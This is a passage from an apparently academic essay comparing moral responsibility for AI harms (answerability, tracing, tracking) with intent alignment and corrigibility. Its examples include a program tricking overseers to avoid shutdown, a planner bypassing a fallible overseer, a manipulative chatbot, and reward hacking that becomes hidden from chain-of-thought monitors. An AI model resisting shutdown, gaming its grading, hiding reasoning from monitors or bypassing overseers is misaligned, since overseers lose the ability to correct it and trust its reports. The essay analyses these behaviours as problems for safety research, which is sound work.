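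This rules out the worst abuses but leaves a problem with the words "in a position to understand". Suppose the warning about tractors is on page 612 of a manual on the commander's desk. She is in a position to read it, but if she is busy planning a battle and has no reason to suspect a problem, she probably won't. An unread warning doesn't protect the farmer, so to prevent accidents, someone has to actually understand the weapon's limits.

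For blame, the weaker requirement is more plausible, since we often blame people for what they should have known, but even there it is controversial. Miller, in *Reasonable Foreseeability and Blameless Ignorance*, argues that Fischer and Tognazzini conflict with the common view that blameless ignorance is an excuse, because they require only that a person could reasonably have foreseen the outcome. If the commander's failure to read page 612 was blameless, it seems unfair to blame her for what followed. Miller thinks tracing should require actual foresight. That would protect her from blame, but it would also protect many people who never thought about risks they ought to have considered, unless we could blame them for not thinking.

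Kozlovski discusses a similar case about hiring. Herbert, who makes the final decisions, rejects April on the recommendation of an accredited program. He has good reason to trust the program and can't see how it works, but it is biased against Black women. In a 2022 paper, the philosopher Kevin Baum and colleagues argued that Herbert isn't blameworthy for the discrimination, because he lacks enough insight into what he is really doing. April may still think somebody owes her an explanation. Kozlovski therefore separates accountability, which concerns who can fairly be blamed, from answerability, which concerns who can explain or justify what happened.

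### Answering without fault

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) bases a theory of responsibility on answerability. Its example is a professor whose AI agent sorts her email, drafts replies and declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she had to approve every message, the agent would save her little time. So she tells it in advance what it is for, what it may not do, which values matter and when to hand a decision back to her. Later she reviews what it has done and revises the instructions. Her review could show, for example, that over a week the agent turned away mostly students who needed supervision, even though each refusal looked sensible by itself.

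Baum and colleagues argue that the professor is answerable for any harm of the kind her role requires her to guard against, even if she was careful and couldn't have foreseen it. They call this strict moral answerability, by analogy with strict liability in law, which doesn't depend on intention or negligence. The students can demand an answer, and she can either justify what happened by showing that the agent's choices were right, or excuse herself by admitting that her instructions were inadequate but showing that she couldn't reasonably have known. She is open to blame only if she can do neither.

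The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people can't be answerable for a harm unless they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply from Kiener's earlier work, which distinguishes two kinds of opportunity. The professor may have had no chance to stop the particular message that revealed a confidential draft, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks in general, and taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against leaks.

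This avoids much of the trouble that Vargas found with tracing. The professor doesn't have to have foreseen the leak, as long as she was responsible for protecting confidentiality and could do something to protect it. One person also doesn't have to combine two kinds of understanding. Baum and colleagues hold that the provider of an agent is answerable if the agent fails to follow reasonable instructions, and that a user and a provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm. After the farmer's death, this would prevent the commander and the weapon's makers from each referring his family to the other. But the theory covers one human user with one or more agents, and Baum and colleagues say it needs more work before it can cover several people who share the oversight, as people in a chain of command usually do.

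Even if the professor did nothing wrong, the person whose draft leaked is entitled to an explanation from her in particular, because protecting the draft was her job. An outside investigator could explain the leak just as well, as the BFU explained the collision over Überlingen, but would not be answerable for it. Being entitled to the professor's answer may be worth something even when that answer excuses her. It might partly satisfy Sparrow, who wanted someone to answer for each death in war, although an explanation is much less than the punishment he had in mind.

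The precautions also have to be real. Maria has no say in the design of her console, so she had no earlier chance to guard against its faults. Strict answerability therefore gives the company no reason to make her answer for them. Baum and colleagues warn that a professor could write instructions and keep records merely for show. They say nobody should deploy a high-risk agent until people can properly oversee it, and they think current agents probably don't meet their requirements.

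The theory ensures that someone must answer for what happens, which is less than the control Fischer and Ravizza had in mind. A dog's owner may owe her neighbour an explanation when the dog gets through a sound fence and bites him, but she didn't guide the bite. Likewise, the professor may have to answer for a message she would never have sent.

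## How tracking reasons differs from intent alignment and corrigibility

The professor's agent may have been trying to help when it sent the message she would never have sent. If so, AI safety researchers would say that it was aligned with her intent but made a mistake. They would also want to know whether it was corrigible, meaning whether it would let her stop it. The tracking condition is about whether the professor, her agent and her university together respond to the reasons for keeping a draft confidential, and neither intent alignment nor corrigibility settles that.

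### An AI that tries to help

An AI has intent alignment if it is trying to do what the people it serves want. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed this definition in 2018 and used the name in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He compares such an AI to a human assistant who works hard but can misunderstand instructions. Suppose the assistant buys apples because he thinks his employer likes them, when she prefers oranges. He is still aligned, because he was trying to get her what she wanted. Learning more about her tastes would make him better at his job without making him more aligned.

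Separating trying from succeeding makes sense because an AI that wants to help will probably welcome correction when it makes a mistake, whereas one with some other aim may hide what it is doing. But the separation can make mistakes seem less serious than they are, since a well-meaning AI with a lot of power could do great harm before anyone corrected it.

People often use "alignment" more broadly. Srinivasan and colleagues, for example, applied the word to whole teams of AI agents. The alignment assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers cheating and overreach. These are behaviors, although people usually care about them because of what they suggest about the model's aims.

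### An AI that accepts correction

Corrigibility is the property of an AI that does not resist being corrected, changed or shut down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four minimum requirements:

1. The AI tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers.
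4. It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or creates other AIs.

Corrigibility is harder to achieve than it sounds. Suppose a program that plans bus routes tries to get the highest score it can. A normal day's work scores 10, shutting down scores 2, and there is a 50% chance that the planners will press the shutdown button, so its expected score is 6. If it loses 1 point by tricking the planners into leaving the button alone, it will still score 9, so it has a reason to trick them. If the designers raise the score for shutting down to 15, the program does best by provoking the planners into pressing the button, perhaps by planning a dangerous route.

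Setting both scores at 10 removes both incentives. But a program indifferent to the button has no particular reason to keep it working, or to avoid creating other programs that ignore it. Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all their conditions. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson 2024) instead proposes building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, and argues that such AIs needn't manipulate people into shutting them down.

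Companies have adopted parts of the idea without waiting for a complete solution. In principles published in January 2026, Anthropic asked its Claude models not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct them, though they may object openly or decline to take part in something they think is wrong. Google tested whether its Gemini 4 Argon model would sabotage safety monitoring when tempted to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that it didn't, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

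### Four differences

| | Intent alignment | Corrigibility | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What we assess | What the AI is trying to do | Whether the AI accepts and supports correction | How the whole system's behaviour varies with reasons and facts |
| Whose reasons count | Those of the people the AI serves | Those of the people who may correct it | The relevant moral reasons of users, designers, lawmakers or others |
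| Is competence included? | No, beyond the little an AI needs to try at all | Only competence at being corrected | Yes |
| Must someone be responsible? | No | No, though someone must be able to correct it | Not for tracking itself, but the tracing condition requires it |

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare a system that tracks reasons to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature. The mercury has no aims, and a system can likewise track reasons whether or not any machine in it has aims. The tracking condition therefore applies to a lock on a blood cabinet as well as to an AI agent.

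The second difference explains why John's car disconnected the steering wheel and pulled over at a wreck that he wanted to drive past. A car aligned with John would probably have driven on, and a car that John could correct would have let him take the wheel. His car instead tracked the lawmakers' reasons for the duty to rescue. It might still be corrigible by its manufacturer, so we need to specify who should be able to correct it.

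Tracking reasons requires competence, because a system can't respond to a fact that no part of it can detect. A car that has the goal of stopping for wheelchair users but can't detect them may be perfectly intent-aligned. It may also be corrigible, accepting every update its engineers send. But it still fails to track the reason to brake until an update enables it to detect wheelchair users.

Corrigibility is closest to what Fischer calls regulative control, since it preserves people's power to make the AI do something else, whether or not they use that power. The tracking condition comes from guidance control, and Fischer thinks a person can be responsible with guidance control alone. A company still needs an off switch to prevent harm, even if it could be responsible for the harm without one.

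### An unread inbox, a selfish program and a careless planner

Suppose Maria's company uses an AI agent to plan its routes. The agent has the same goal as the planners, to get passengers home safely, and it would stop if they told it to. The city sends warnings about flooded roads to an inbox that nobody has checked since an employee retired. One night the agent sends a bus into a flooded underpass.

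The agent was aligned and corrigible, but the system didn't respond to the flood. The company could give the agent better aims or make it easier to shut down without making the next flood any safer. A well-meaning agent might have asked the planners whether any roads were flooded, and Christiano expects an aligned AI to ask when a decision is important enough. But if the planners didn't know about the inbox either, they would have answered that they had heard of no floods.

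In a second company, the agent's only goal is to keep to the timetable, and it would drive through a crowd to do so. It can propose routes but can't start a bus. A separate program checks each route against the city's warnings, the buses have independent brakes, and a planner approves unusual changes. With these safeguards, the company's buses avoid floods and stop for people even though the agent is badly misaligned. Banks similarly audit cashiers instead of trusting all of them to be honest.

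Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a clever enough AI may find a way around restrictions that looked solid to its makers. They compare restricting such a system to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element, when the sensible response is to redesign the heating.

Their objection also shows a weakness in testing for tracking. If we vary only the weather and the traffic, the second company's system responds well every time. We would also have to vary what the agent can do, for instance by asking how the buses would behave if the agent discovered the password for the braking software. A company that replaces its agent with a more capable one should therefore not rely on the old test results, even if the buses and the rules are the same. Constraints can be useful while people work on the agent's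 aims, but having them is a poor reason to stop that work.

At a third company, the agent is aligned and corrigible, the warnings arrive, and every route change goes to a planner who can reject it. He approves 300 changes an hour without reading them. The agent has left him in charge, but his approvals don't depend on the reasons for or against each change.

### What deferring to a person is worth

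*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studied when it makes sense for an AI to leave decisions to someone who can switch it off. In the game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or say what it plans to do and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

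Suppose the route planner is evaluating a shortcut through snow. The shortcut has a 0.6 probability of getting the passengers home early, which is worth +10 to them, and a 0.4 probability of getting them stuck, which is worth −20. If the planner switches itself off, the value is 0. The human overseer may know more about the road.

| What the program does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Sends the bus without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
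| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Waits for a perfect overseer | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Waits for an overseer who errs at rate *e* | 6 − 14*e* |

The last line accounts for two kinds of mistake. The overseer blocks a good short cut with probability *e*, so good ones contribute 6 × (1 − *e*), and she allows a bad one with probability *e*, which contributes −8*e*. If she errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 4.6. If she errs more than about 43% of the time, the program would do better to switch itself off. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth −1.

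Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational overseer, the robot never loses by waiting, and that it gains if it thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad. The overseer's decision is useful because it depends on whether the plan is good, unlike a lightning strike that disables the robot. The game therefore contains a small version of the tracking condition, since the program responds to the overseer and she has to respond to the snow.

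Using one error rate for both kinds of mistake is a simplification. The planner who approves everything never rejects a good route, but waiting for his approval is then worth −2, the same as not asking. If a planner approved every good route and caught a quarter of the bad ones, the value would rise to 0, and if he caught half, it would rise to 2. So a company could learn more by putting some bad routes in the planner's queue than by counting how often he agrees with the program.

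Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one setting of their formula, the overseer would reject 27% of the good short cuts but allow only 12% of the bad ones, and waiting would be worth about 3.4. The assumption is plausible for someone who can see what is at stake. Maria's screen showed only the word "obstruction", so she could not be more careful when the obstruction was a man than when it was a plastic bag.

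The program's confidence also matters. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the short cut being good. It then estimates that acting at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11*e*, so it will act without asking if the overseer errs more than about 18% of the time. Acting without asking is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't show the child a big red off switch.

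But the program's confidence may be mistaken. If the true probability is still 0.6 and the overseer errs 20% of the time, waiting is actually worth 3.2 and acting is worth −2. The program calculates 6.8 for waiting and 7 for acting, so it bypasses her. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows more generally that errors in the program's model of what people value can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. People most need an off switch when the program is wrong about what they want, but that error may also lead the program to stop them from using it.

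Designers can't avoid the problem just by making the program very uncertain. It would then wait for approval of almost everything, which would make it less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's irrationality. With so much to approve, a careful overseer could also stop being careful and approve 300 changes an hour.

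### Definitions that include the overseer

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, come closer to the idea of a whole system, because they define control partly by what the human does. Their example is a future chatbot whose makers trained it to keep people talking as long as possible. It might talk a user out of leaving, or open a new window after he has told it to stop. They define three properties:

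1. Obedience: if the human requests a shutdown, the AI shuts down with probability 1, along with any other AIs it has created.
2. Vigilance: the human requests a shutdown whenever, given the information the human has, letting the AI continue is expected to be worse than shutting it down.
3. Caution: shutting the AI down is not expected to leave the human below some acceptable level, which they set at 0.

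An AI is "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that the human's expected utility with such an AI is at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks the AI to stop, and an obedient AI does so. The expected outcome is therefore at least as good as if the AI always shut down, which caution guarantees is acceptable. Without caution, the AI could make itself indispensable, like an employee who keeps all the passwords to himself, and then even a vigilant human might not dare to switch it off.

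Carey and Everitt stress that shutdown instructability is a joint property of an AI and a particular human. The same chatbot might be shutdown instructable with an alert adult but not with a tired one. Brink and Nelkin similarly think that the same situation can leave one person a fair opportunity and another none. The 300-an-hour planner isn't vigilant, so his company's agent isn't shutdown instructable with him, even if it would stop when told to.

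Vigilance still requires less than the tracking condition, because it depends on the information a person has. Since most of Maria's alarms were false and emergency stops could hurt passengers, pressing "continue" may have been the better choice given what she knew, in which case she was vigilant when the bus hit the man. Carey and Everitt's result is about what to expect on average, so it can hold for a system that can't tell a man from a bag, even though such a system fails the tracking condition.

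They also call an AI "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. People don't have to supervise such an AI all the time. One version of their chatbot manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what he says, but it still stops when it should because it has worked out what he really wants. Most people would object to this chatbot even if they never had a bad conversation with it.

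To explain what is wrong, Carey and Everitt suppose that the user came to care only about whether the chatbot obeyed him. The chatbot would still do the opposite of what he said, and he would be better off without it. They call an AI non-obstructive if, after such changes in what people want and how they behave, keeping it running would still be at least as good for them as shutting it down. They prove that, for changes that leave the human as vigilant as before, an AI is non-obstructive if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

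This is the closest thing to a formal link between corrigibility and tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require that a system would behave differently if people's reasons were different, and the manipulative chatbot meets that requirement only while the user's wishes stay within a certain range. But Carey and Everitt's proof concerns one human's values, whereas a bus has to respond to passengers, pedestrians and the law. The proof also doesn't require the human to understand the AI or answer for what it does.

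The definitions are hard to apply. Checking vigilance and caution exactly would require knowing what people truly value, and a designer who knew that could build an AI to pursue it directly. Carey and Everitt accept this and suggest approximations, such as having other AIs debate a plan's merits to help the overseer judge it. Even "shut down" must be defined carefully, because abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous.

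### Written reasoning as evidence

Intent alignment is about what an AI is trying to do, which nobody can observe directly. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of bad aims. In its report, Google warns about relying on this. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's analysis of a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking affected the model's written reasoning. The run was separate from any model Google released. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

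During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

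In a comparable run, once the penalty no longer applied to its reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google had applied the penalty by accident, and Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake as Google. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the training signal for several Claude models. The post adds that misleading reasoning could make deliberate bad behaviour look like an honest mistake. That would be a serious problem for anyone assessing intent alignment, because its definition depends on distinguishing them.

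Written reasoning is still worth reading, since the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks even at the end of Google's run. But it is weak evidence that a system tracks reasons, just as a driver's sincere promise to watch the road is weak evidence that she is watching it. The company can test whether the route planner responds to floods by changing the flood warnings and seeing where the buses go. But such tests would give the same result for an agent that cares about passengers and one that cares only about passing tests. The difference might appear only when the second agent could tell that nobody was testing it. Behaviour is therefore better evidence of whether an AI tracks reasons now, but its aims, if we can discover them, are a better guide to what it will do in situations nobody has tested.

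### Is tracking a form of the alignment problem?

Kozlovski suggests that tracking can be understood as a form of the alignment problem, one that is solved when a system can identify, weigh and respond to the relevant reasons. Whether this is right depends on what "alignment" means. If it means getting AI to do what it ought to do, the two problems overlap a great deal, because both involve deciding whose values count and what to do when those values conflict.

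The remark is wrong about intent alignment, since a system can have either property without the other. It could also encourage people to look for the solution inside the AI. Kozlovski himself counts roads, laws and institutions as parts of the system, and someone reading the city's emails would improve tracking at Maria's company without changing the agent. Baum and colleagues describe four kinds of failure for AI agents: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. Specification and inspection can fail even when the agent does everything it was told. The professor may have left something out of her instructions, or not properly checked what the agent did.

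Even in the broad sense, alignment also leaves out the 2018 theory's tracing condition. An AI that ran the city's buses, responded to every flood and pedestrian, and weighed people's interests fairly would solve Kozlovski's version of the alignment problem. But it could still fail the tracing condition, as the driverless train that nobody understands does.
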